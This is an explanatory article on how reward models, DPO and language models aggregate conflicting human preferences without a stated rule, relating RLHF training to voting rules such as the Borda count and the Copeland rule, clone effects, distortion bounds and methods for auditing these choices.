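# How learned systems combine conflicting human preferences, and whether the result can be audited

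## What does it mean for a system to aggregate preferences without a stated rule?

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one choice or ranking for the group. Elections, juries and hiring committees all do this, usually by a procedure fixed beforehand. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, took its modern form in the 1950s with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow.

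Many AI systems now also aggregate preferences. A company that trains a chatbot asks many people to judge its answers. Those people disagree, often for good reasons, but the trained chatbot has one pattern of behaviour. Similarly, four friends might tell a language model what they each like to eat and ask it to pick one restaurant. In neither case did anyone write down how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. This is implicit aggregation, in which many people's preferences are combined as a by-product of training or prompting, without a stated rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of research on learned voting rules and auctions, argues that many machine learning systems already work as social choice mechanisms, often "without explicit normative scrutiny".

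### Five people and three answers

For example, five people might compare three chatbot answers to the same question. Three of them rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. The full list of their preferences is called a preference profile, and a procedure that turns a profile into one group choice or ranking is called an aggregation rule.

Majority rule takes the answers two at a time. Three people out of five prefer A to B, and the same three prefer A to C, so A beats each rival with 60% of the vote. An option that wins all its head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet. The Borda count, which bears the name of Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, instead scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each other option:

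| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average (Borda count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

B wins by this rule. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the more familiar version, in which each voter awards two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. Here A gets six points, B seven and C two, which is the same order on a different scale.

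Either winner can be defended. A majority prefers A to every other option, but two in five people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Many people also find it odd that the Borda count's choice between A and B can depend on where people rank C. Suppose the three people in the majority now rank A over C over B. B's average falls to 0.4 and A's stays at 0.6, so A becomes the Borda winner, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

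Other rules conflict too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three established rules each produce a different ranking and a different winner. The voters' preferences alone do not determine the result, so any system that returns a single answer has in effect added a judgement about whose preferences should give way.

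### Pooling comparisons during training

The best-known case of implicit aggregation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Lambert now describes RLHF as only one component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. It remains the main tool for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where people also have the most room to disagree.

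The aggregation happens in the middle step. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The developer merges the marks of all the annotators into pooled comparisons, a dataset of judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" with no record of who made them. The reward model is a network that learns from this dataset to give each answer a score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

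P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices.

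In the final step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because optimising for the score alone can move it far away. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the standard form of the effective reward for an answer y to a prompt x as r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. This step uses only the reward model's scores, with no record of the annotators' disagreement.

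The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise because it assumes that judges are imperfectly reading a single scale of quality. Suppose 60% of the comparisons between two answers favour the first. One hesitant person who picks it six times in ten would produce that figure, and so would five people with firm views, three of whom always pick it. The reward model receives the same data either way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but that the reward model does not get as input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the criterion in use, since developers sometimes merge comparisons judged on helpfulness with comparisons judged on harmlessness.

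In the five-person example, A's score has to exceed B's by about 0.41 to reproduce the 60% who prefer A to B, and it has to exceed C's by the same amount to reproduce the 60% who prefer A to C. But then B and C have equal scores, and the formula predicts an even split between them, although all five people prefer B to C. Since no three scores fit the data, training finds the scores that minimise the total error. That compromise is the aggregation rule, though nobody selected it as one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that under idealised conditions it follows the Borda count, which would put B first.

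The compromise depends on technical choices that look neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to how developers sample comparisons, how they model the annotators and which loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) they use. On this account, there is no neutral "human preference" for pooling to recover. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents choosing a loss function as close to choosing a voting rule, since different losses can favour different winners on the same data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to using a reward model, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The survey says DPO "inherits the same aggregation problem" because it also lacks any account of whose preferences count.

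### Combining views given in a prompt

In the other setting, people state their preferences openly and a trained language model has to combine them when it responds. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, studies a simple version in which two users each rate five options and the model recommends one option for both. Du considers two long-standing rules from research on group recommendation. The additive rule picks the option with the highest sum of ratings. The "least misery" rule scores each option by the lower of its two ratings and picks the option with the highest score.

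Suppose one restaurant gets a 10 from the first user and a 3 from the second, while another gets a 6 and a 5. The additive rule selects the first restaurant, by 13 to 11. Least misery selects the second, because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 3. Du calls two established rules that disagree on a profile, or set of ratings, "witness rules", because their disagreement shows that the profile alone does not settle the choice. Other rules may also be reasonable, but one disagreement is enough to show that a model that names a restaurant has also settled how to combine the ratings.

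The two settings differ in ways that matter for auditing. A prompt contains the whole profile, with each preference attached to a person. In training, the profile is never assembled in one place, since each annotator judges a small number of pairs and each pair reaches a small number of annotators. Training also fixes one compromise for every later user, whereas a model that reads preferences in a prompt may combine them differently from one day to the next, or when the wording changes. Pooled training has a loss function that theorists can analyse. Aggregation in a prompt has no comparable formula, so an auditor can only study the model's behaviour. The settings also overlap, because earlier pooled comparisons have usually shaped some of the habits of the model that reads the friends' tastes.

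### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Arrow's theorem limits the prospect of finding a single best rule to build into every system. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of the following conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of people. The rule must accept every possible combination of rankings. It must always return a ranking, which may have ties but not cycles. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. No one person may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. Finally, the group's ordering of x and y must depend only on how people order x and y, a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

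Majority rule can produce cycles. If one person ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count violates independence, as the change of mind about C showed.

The theorem's implications for AI are disputed. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to RLHF and concludes that any rule which respects unanimity, avoids cycles and satisfies independence must give all authority to a single annotator. The deduction is sound, but it applies only to systems that satisfy independence. A reward model cannot produce a cycle, because its scores are numbers. If it ranks answers by the Borda count, it violates independence and no annotator is a dictator.

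Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, add that RLHF differs from an election, where voters can rank all the candidates on a fixed list. In RLHF, the possible answers are unlimited, the annotators may not represent the population, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. Established theorems therefore must be adjusted before they apply. Dai and Fleisig also warn against naively concluding that public input into AI is hopeless; which conditions are worth insisting on depends on the decision. An and Du likewise treat Arrow-style results as suggestive for RLHF but not decisive.

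Arrow's theorem does not always apply to preferences in a prompt. It allows only rankings as input, while Du's users give ratings, which carry more information. If people use a shared scale in the same way, ordering the options by their median rating meets suitably reworded versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. But the additive and least-misery rules can still give different results for the same ratings, so the need to choose a rule does not depend on Arrow's impossibility result.

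### Three kinds of audit

An outsider may want to examine how a system chooses between conflicting preferences when that choice is hidden in training or in a model's response to a prompt. Some researchers want designers to write the rule down from the start. For systems without a written rule, "audit" can mean an outcome check, a prediction test or an explanation test, and a system may pass one and fail another.

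In an outcome check, the auditor examines whether the results treat people as they should, according to a standard fixed in advance. A weak standard is respect for unanimity. All five people in the example prefer B to C, so C must not win, and a system that returns A or B passes. If the standard is that a Condorcet winner must always win, only a system that returns A passes. The auditor needs a defensible view of fairness and a good choice of cases, but doesn't need to know how the system works. A system passes when it meets the standard across a declared range of profiles, within a stated rate of error. Random sampling covers that range poorly because, as An and Du note, the conditions in social choice theory often matter only on rare profiles, so the auditor has to construct those profiles deliberately.

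A prediction test checks whether an outsider can predict a system's results on new cases. The auditor studies some past results, commits to forecasts for new profiles, and then runs the system. To pass, the forecasts must be right clearly more often than a simple baseline, on profiles where plausible rules disagree. A correct forecast of B when all five people rank B first doesn't count, because any plausible rule would choose B. Predictability and fairness are separate properties. A system that always obeys whichever person the prompt names first is perfectly predictable but would fail most outcome checks. If a system instead tossed a coin between A and B, it would respect unanimity in the example, but nobody could predict its choice better than chance.

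The explanation test is harder because the auditor wants to know whether a stated reason is the real one, and agreement with past results is weak evidence for that. Du cautions that a model whose pick coincides with the additive winner has not necessarily added anything up. Suppose a system returns B in the five-person example and explains that it chose the one answer nobody ranked last. The Borda count would also have produced B. The auditor can separate the two by presenting another profile, in which three people rank B over C over A and two rank A over C over B. Now C is the only answer that nobody ranks last, while B still has the highest Borda count, at 0.6 against 0.5 for C. If the system returns B again, its stated reason was not the real one, or was only part of it. To pass, an explanation has to hold up under many such interventions, with results that change when the factor it cites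 changes and stay the same when only other factors change.

An auditor can run that second profile in seconds on a model that takes preferences from a prompt. The equivalent experiment on a reward model requires changing the pooled comparisons and retraining, which only someone with the data and computing power can do.

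## What voting rule does a reward model follow when it is trained on pooled comparisons?

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that idealised training gives one answer a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the equation again in 1952, and Lowell Anderson and colleagues tied it to Borda voting in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF.

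Real training rarely meets the theorem's conditions, and the rule can change when one of them fails.

### Why training produces the Borda count

The theorem covers one prompt and a fixed list of candidate answers. It assumes unlimited data, so that the recorded share of people who prefer one answer to another equals the true share. It also assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the model can give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores.

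Suppose training nudges the score of one answer, y, upwards. The predicted chance that y beats each rival then rises. This improves the fit where the model was predicting too few wins for y, and worsens it where the model was predicting too many. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the net effect is proportional to the predicted share of wins minus the observed share, averaged over the rivals. At the best-fitting scores no nudge helps, so the two averages must be equal for every answer:

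average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the model's predicted count for y, which increases with y's score. Counting each answer as tying with itself makes the left-hand side the same function of the score for every answer, without changing the answers' order. So an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

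Developers often add regularisation, here a small penalty on large scores. Without it there may be no best fit, because raising the score of an answer that wins every comparison always improves the fit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, with the penalty, the observed average equals the predicted average plus λr(y), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Both terms in that sum rise with the score, so the order is still the Borda order.

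In the five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Solving the equations without a penalty, and setting the average score to zero, gives B a score of 0.62, A 0.31 and C −0.93. The fitted model makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Share who actually prefer the first | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
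| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Every prediction is off by 0.18, but the errors cancel for each answer. For example, A gets too few predicted wins against B and too many against C. The model also predicts that most people prefer B to A, when three out of five prefer A. More data would not correct this, because the model already has the exact shares.

The result does not depend on everyone agreeing about B and C. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a nearly identical case in which 90% prefer B to C, and B still comes first.

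They also checked the theorem in a small simulation. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option was worth its own number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip made it worth either twice its number or nothing, so its average worth was still its number. By the definition of the Borda count, an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, while one just above wins about 45%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average worth. The simulation confirms the mathematics in a setting that nearly satisfies the assumptions, but it does not test a production reward model.

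Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. It tends to pick a compromise that few people object to and to rank divisive answers lower. The classic criticism is that this rewards blandness. Whether it serves people well also depends on how strongly they feel, which the comparisons do not record.

### The list of candidates affects the winner

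In practice, some answers appear in more comparisons than others. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that allows for this. The rule becomes a weighted Borda count, which scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn rival, with rivals that appear more often counting for more.

The weights can decide the winner. In the five-person example, B's win rate against C is 1.0 and A's is 0.6. Against A or B, counting ties as half a win, B's win rate is 0.1 lower than A's. So B gets the higher score only if C, which is nobody's first choice, makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. If the language model that writes the candidates rarely produces C, the reward model will put A first.

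Adding a candidate can have the same effect. Suppose the developer adds A′, a slightly worse copy of A that everyone ranks just below A. Nobody changes their mind about A, B or C. With all pairs equally likely again, the shares become:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against A′ | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
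| A′ | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.27 |

The winner changes from B to A because A always beats its new rival, while B loses to its new rival 60% of the time. Solving for the scores gives 0.80 for A and 0.33 for B, so A now leads by 0.47, whereas B previously led by 0.31.

Adding copies of A can change the result even if the copies are no worse than the original. If people split evenly between the versions of A, two versions are not enough to change the result, three bring A level with B, and four put every version of A ahead. This happens because the extra versions reduce C's share of the candidates. With four versions of A, C is one of six candidates, which is below the threshold of a fifth.

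Social choice theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Elections seldom have many clones, but language models produce them constantly. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few responses, which reappear as paraphrases, reordered explanations, or longer and shorter versions. How many versions of each response annotators see depends on sampling and filtering as well as on people's preferences.

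Procaccia and colleagues formalised this worry as a requirement. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate of an answer barely changes the other scores, and the duplicate scores almost the same as the original. They proved that standard Bradley-Terry training fails this requirement, even with regularisation. They instead weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so two near-identical answers share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. They proved that this weighted version is robust. They also tested both methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators and neural networks as reward models. Adding clones shifted the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

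Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of distance between answers, so the developer still has to decide which answers count as close. The proof also assumes that people's choices change only gradually as answers change, so they should split almost evenly between near-duplicates. A′ breaks that assumption because everyone prefers A to it. Suppose A and A′ each get half the weight that A had before. If people split evenly between the two, B wins again, with a weighted count of 0.63 against 0.57 for A. If everyone still prefers A to A′, A stays ahead, by 0.65 to 0.63. The weighting therefore handles harmless paraphrases better than clearly inferior copies.

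### One label per pair, or a majority vote first

The theorem also assumes that the data contain the true preference shares, such as 60% for A over B, but many datasets hold only one judgement for each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this explains why RLHF works well despite following a rule that can overrule majorities.

With one label per pair, every recorded share is either 0 or 1, so an answer's average share of wins is the fraction of rivals it beats. Ranking answers by how many rivals they beat is called the Copeland rule, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues proved that training on such data has this property, which they call Condorcet consistency. It also has pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if the majority verdicts on all the pairs fit together into a ranking, training recovers that ranking.

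But the "majority" on each pair is a single person. Suppose a different annotator, picked at random from the five, judges each pair in the example. A, the Condorcet winner among the five people, beats both rivals in the recorded labels with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B beats both with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get the same score. Xiao and colleagues proved consistency with the labels that the developer happened to collect, and those labels can differ a good deal from the views of the population.

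With only one label per pair, the reward model also fails to meet two weaker-looking conditions. It violates Pareto optimality, the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem, when three labels form a cycle, because the scores are then equal even though the only recorded judgement on each pair favours one side. Xiao and colleagues consider this failure unavoidable when labels can be cyclic. The other condition, majority consistency, requires that an answer ranked first by more than half of people wins, which is hard even to define without full rankings.

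The way companies collect data complicates the matter further. Xiao and colleagues cite a procedure, described in 2022, in which one labeller ranks between four and nine answers to a prompt. This gives between 6 and 36 comparisons, all from the same person, so the data contain no disagreement about that prompt. Labellers can disagree only across prompts, because different people rank the answers to different prompts. However, a single reward model is trained on all the prompts. If it scores the answers to many similar prompts similarly, it in effect receives many people's labels on the same choice, and the share who prefer one answer can again be a figure such as 60%. The Borda count then describes the result better than the Copeland rule. This follows from combining the two theorems, and an experiment could test it by varying how similar the prompts are.

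Developers who can pay for several labels per pair can instead take a majority vote on each pair and train on only the majority label. Xiao and colleagues proved that, when everyone has a complete ranking, this method gives the Copeland rule and satisfies all four conditions. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already use only the majority label, on the view that minority labels are noise.

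In the five-person example, the vote makes A the winner, with two wins to B's one and C's none. A still wins after A′ is added. In other cases, though, adding a clone can change the result under the Copeland rule. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer has one win and they tie. Adding a slightly worse copy of A gives A and C two wins each and leaves B with one.

The majority vote also discards the size of each majority. The 60% preference for A over B now counts as much as the unanimous preference for B over C, although the difference between them is what put B first under the Borda count. The same five people therefore get a different winner depending on whether their labels are first reduced to majority votes, which looks like routine data cleaning. An auditor who reads only the reward model's training code, and not the code that prepared the labels, could easily misidentify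 the voting rule.

Developers cannot implement some voting rules using only pairwise shares, however they process them. Siththaranjan and colleagues considered rules that award points according to an option's place in each person's ranking. They proved that, among these rules, the shares determine the results of only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it. The shares do not determine how many first choices each option has, for example. Suppose one person ranks B over A over C and another ranks C over A over B. Every pair splits evenly, and B and C have one first choice each. If the two people instead rank A over B over C and C over B over A, every pair still splits evenly, so pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two groups, but A and C now have one first choice each.

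### When the scores are not free

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives other answers. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it must score similar answers in similar ways. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple form of this restriction, which they call linear social choice. Each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights, which are the same for every answer. In some reward models that come close to this design, a frozen language model supplies the features and a trainable final layer supplies the weights.

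The Borda count, which applies when scores are unconstrained, satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are linear, Bradley-Terry training can fail both. So can training with a broad family of other convex losses, which developers favour because they are easy to minimise. Uneven sampling of pairs does not explain the failure, because the proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often.

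A simplified version of their construction shows how an answer that everyone prefers can lose. Suppose the features are length and warmth, and that answer E is slightly shorter than answer D and warmer by an even smaller amount. The majority likes long answers but cares far more about warmth, so it prefers E. The minority dislikes long answers and is indifferent to warmth, so it prefers E too. The model learns its weights mostly from comparisons between other answers that differ more. Those comparisons show that most people favour length, but they record only which answer each person preferred, so they may not show how much more the majority cares about warmth. The fitted weights are then positive for length and only modest for warmth, so the model scores D above E.

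The comparisons between D and E do little to prevent this. Two answers with nearly identical features must get nearly identical scores, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the total loss. Halpern and colleagues describe such a pair as lying in a weak direction of the fit, because other comparisons have more influence on the shared weights even though everyone agrees on which answer in the pair is better.

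Ge and colleagues found that taking a majority vote first and basing the loss on the majority verdicts achieves pairwise majority consistency with linear scores. But they also proved that any linear rule that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They designed a different rule, leximax Copeland, that meets both conditions by requiring the final ranking to respect unanimous preferences.

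These proofs show that bad cases exist, but they don't estimate how often such cases arise in real data. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, since many developers train the features along with the weights. They add that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have since extended the failure result to richer kinds of reward model. The Borda theorem does not guarantee that a reward model respects unanimity once it has to generalise, so an auditor needs to test for it.

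### Richer features expose more disagreement

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that giving a model more detailed features, a natural response to problems with fixed ones, has a drawback. "Representation" in the title refers to the model's embedding, the list of numbers that encodes an answer, not to the representation of people or groups. "Rationalizability" means that a single set of scores could account for the pooled preferences.

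The best possible predictor predicts the true share for every pair. A reward model's excess loss over this predictor is exactly the sum of two parts. The embedding loss arises when people distinguish between answers that the embedding does not, which forces the model to give those answers the same score. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding preserves but no single set of scores can fit.

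The example has three answers. Two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. A crude embedding gives the first and third answers the same code, so the model has to predict an even split between them. A finer embedding separates all three. To fit the shares, the first answer would then have to score about 0.69 above the second, the second 0.69 above the third, and the third 0.69 above the first, which is impossible. The finer embedding removes the embedding loss but exposes an agreement cost.

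Dong and colleagues proved lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost. As the embedding becomes more detailed, the first bound falls and the second rises. They then measured both quantities on synthetic data and on three sets of human preferences, covering jokes, types of sushi and chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

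The first finding is more secure than the second. A finer embedding that keeps every distinction made by a coarser one still allows every set of scores the coarser one allowed. With unlimited data, perfect fitting and no other limits on the scores, the lowest achievable total error therefore cannot rise. In the three-answer example it stays the same, because the best fit gives all three answers equal scores under either embedding. The error only moves from one part to the other. If the total rises with more detail, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect fitting or the bounds that the theorem places on the scores. The experiments are therefore a weak reason to prefer a cruder reward model.

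The embedding helps define which answers count as separate candidates. If it gives A and A′ the same code, it merges them into one option, which removes some of the harm that clones do. But it may also merge two answers that people see as importantly different, and then no voting rule can take their disagreement about those answers into account. Dong and colleagues also show that training the embedding and the scores together is not guaranteed to find a good balance between the two kinds of error.

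### Direct preference optimisation follows the same order

The Borda result also holds for DPO under the same idealised conditions, because DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss. It replaces the score with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the model in training is to give an answer than the model it started from. Answers with higher Borda counts therefore grow in probability by a larger factor. Halpern and colleagues derive the same ordering for RLHF with a reward model, assuming that the final optimisation step works perfectly. Clones and uneven sampling also complicate the result for DPO because they change the Borda counts themselves, and Dong and colleagues extend their two-part split of the loss to DPO.

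In both methods, the Borda count determines which answers gain the most probability in proportional terms, but the answer with the highest Borda count may not be the most probable. Suppose the starting model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and that training produces the scores from the five-person example. With β set to 1, ideal optimisation raises B from 20% to 29%, the largest proportional gain, but A rises to 65% and remains the most common answer. With β set to 0.1, which weakens the pull towards the starting model, B reaches 88% and A falls to 12%. An outsider who knew the aggregation rule and all five people's preferences would still need the starting probabilities and the value of β to predict which answer the finished model gives most often.

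## How well does the pooled model serve the people whose preferences went into it?

A comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much the choice mattered to them, so a model can follow the Borda count and still serve people badly.

### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. A company trains it on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Among other things, they judge whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

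Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility (a measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone) when they see the grant information, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10 units. Showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. The reward model then scores the grant answer about 1.4 points below the alternative, and training steers the chatbot away from it. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units or only 2, even though with a gain of 2 it would be better on average to leave the grant out.

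Pooled training can also fail to rank the answer with the highest average utility first, even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. In the five-person example, suppose the three people in the majority value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other two value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The average utilities are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, and the majority prefers A to B and C, and B to C. Pooled training still ranks B first because B has the highest Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist.

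Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of candidates that each person likes less, averaged over everyone. An answer that changes someone's life therefore counts the same as one that is slightly better than the rest, if each is at the top of a person's list. They note that this can also be a safeguard, since a system that followed the strongest feelings could cater to a few people with extreme preferences.

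Each person's utility for an answer deviates from the average. Pooled training ranks answers by average utility if these deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. Of two answers, the one with the higher average then beats each rival more often, so it has a higher Borda count. The theorem also needs a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions meet. The assumption about deviations fits random errors of judgement better than real conflicts of interest. In the college example, it fails if the alternative is worth zero to everyone, because the alternative's deviations are then all zero, while those for the grant answer are −2.2 for 80% of users and +8.8 for the rest.

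### Hesitation reveals some of the missing strength

So far everyone has always picked the answer they prefer. People are less consistent when they barely care, and their inconsistency carries information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, gave each person a separate Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1:

P(person picks x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

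Here u is that person's own utility and β measures how reliably their choices follow it. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, but it works as an inverse temperature, which is what *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) calls it. At β = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as β grows people approach certainty in choosing the answer they prefer. If someone choosing between their best and worst possible answers would pick the worst 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

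In the college example, suppose that on this scale the grant answer is worth 1 to low-income students and 0 to everyone else, while the alternative is worth 0 to low-income students and 0.1 to everyone else. The grant answer still has the higher average, at 0.20 against 0.08.

| β | Low-income users who pick the grant answer | High-income users who pick it | All users who pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
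| 1 | 73% | 48% | 53% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 39% | 51% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 27% | 42% |

The grant answer wins at the two lower values of β because the high-income users hardly care, so their votes nearly cancel out. The result flips at a β of about 5. Noisy choices therefore help here, but only if the developer collects enough of them to detect a majority of 51% or 53%.

This relies on the strong assumption that β is the same for everyone. The model treats hesitation as weak preference, so it gives too little weight to the preferences of a person who judges carelessly, however much the answer matters to them.

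### Distortion and its bounds

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity called distortion, which they adapted from research on voting:

distortion of a method = worst case over populations of (best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers)

The definition assumes unlimited comparisons, so it leaves out errors from small samples. "Best achievable" means the best result a developer could get if they knew everyone's utilities and kept the trained model within the same distance of its starting point. The worst case also covers every possible starting model and every distance limit. In the college example with β = 10, a method that drops the grant answer delivers 0.08 when 0.20 was possible, so its distortion is at least 2.5.

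The best guarantee belongs to Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative to RLHF that uses no scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons on average. Without a limit on distance, this is a known voting rule called maximal lotteries, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF has a distortion of at most

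(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

NLHF's distortion is about β/2 for large β. At β = 4.6 it is 2.34, so NLHF delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. There is also a proof that no method can guarantee less distortion from one comparison per person, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

The bound comes from the shape of the logistic curve. At β = 4.6, a person who gains 0.1 from an answer picks it 61% of the time, 11 points above chance, while a person who gains 1 picks it 99% of the time, 49 points above chance. A preference ten times as strong therefore moves the votes only about four times as much. The bound is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope up to the strongest possible preference, so it measures the largest such undercount.

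The guarantees for RLHF are weaker, and those for DPO are the same as for RLHF because the two methods are equivalent in this model:

| Method | No limit on distance from the starting model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About β/2 for large β | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | About β for large β | At least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of pairing answers |

Without a limit, RLHF selects the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the NLHF bound. Alipour and Goyal proved an upper bound of twice the NLHF bound when all pairs count equally. This lowers the upper bound from 5.5 to 4.7 at β = 4.6, but the older bound is tighter when β is below about 3.8. They proved the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, so taking a majority vote on each pair before training does not worsen this guarantee.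 Choosing the answer with the most first-place votes does much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially in β or in proportion to the number of answers, whichever is smaller.

### Why the sampling of pairs matters

The exponential result arises when annotators mostly see answers that the trained model will hardly ever give. In a numerical version of the construction by Gölz and colleagues, a question has a detailed, a brief and a technical answer. For 96% of people, the detailed answer is worth 1, the brief one 0.2 and the technical one 0. The remaining 4% value the technical answer at 1 and the other two at 0. β is again 4.6.

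Suppose the detailed answer appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as either of the others. The brief and technical answers are then compared almost entirely with the detailed one. The technical answer wins 4.9% of the time, thanks to its few supporters, and the brief answer wins 4.4%, so the reward model scores the technical answer higher. Annotators would pick the brief answer over the technical one 69% of the time, but they rarely see that pair.

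This does no harm if the finished model can give the detailed answer. But suppose the starting model almost never writes it, and the limit on distance prevents training from making it common. That leaves the other two answers, and RLHF moves the model towards the technical one, whose average utility is 0.04, instead of the brief one, whose average utility is 0.19. In versions of this example, the ratio grows exponentially with β. A hundred near-copies of the detailed answer would have the same effect as showing one version a hundred times as often.

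In the example, the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. If the developer instead pairs particular answers together, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed β. NLHF keeps its guarantee in both cases because it uses the win rate for each pair, regardless of how often the pair appears.

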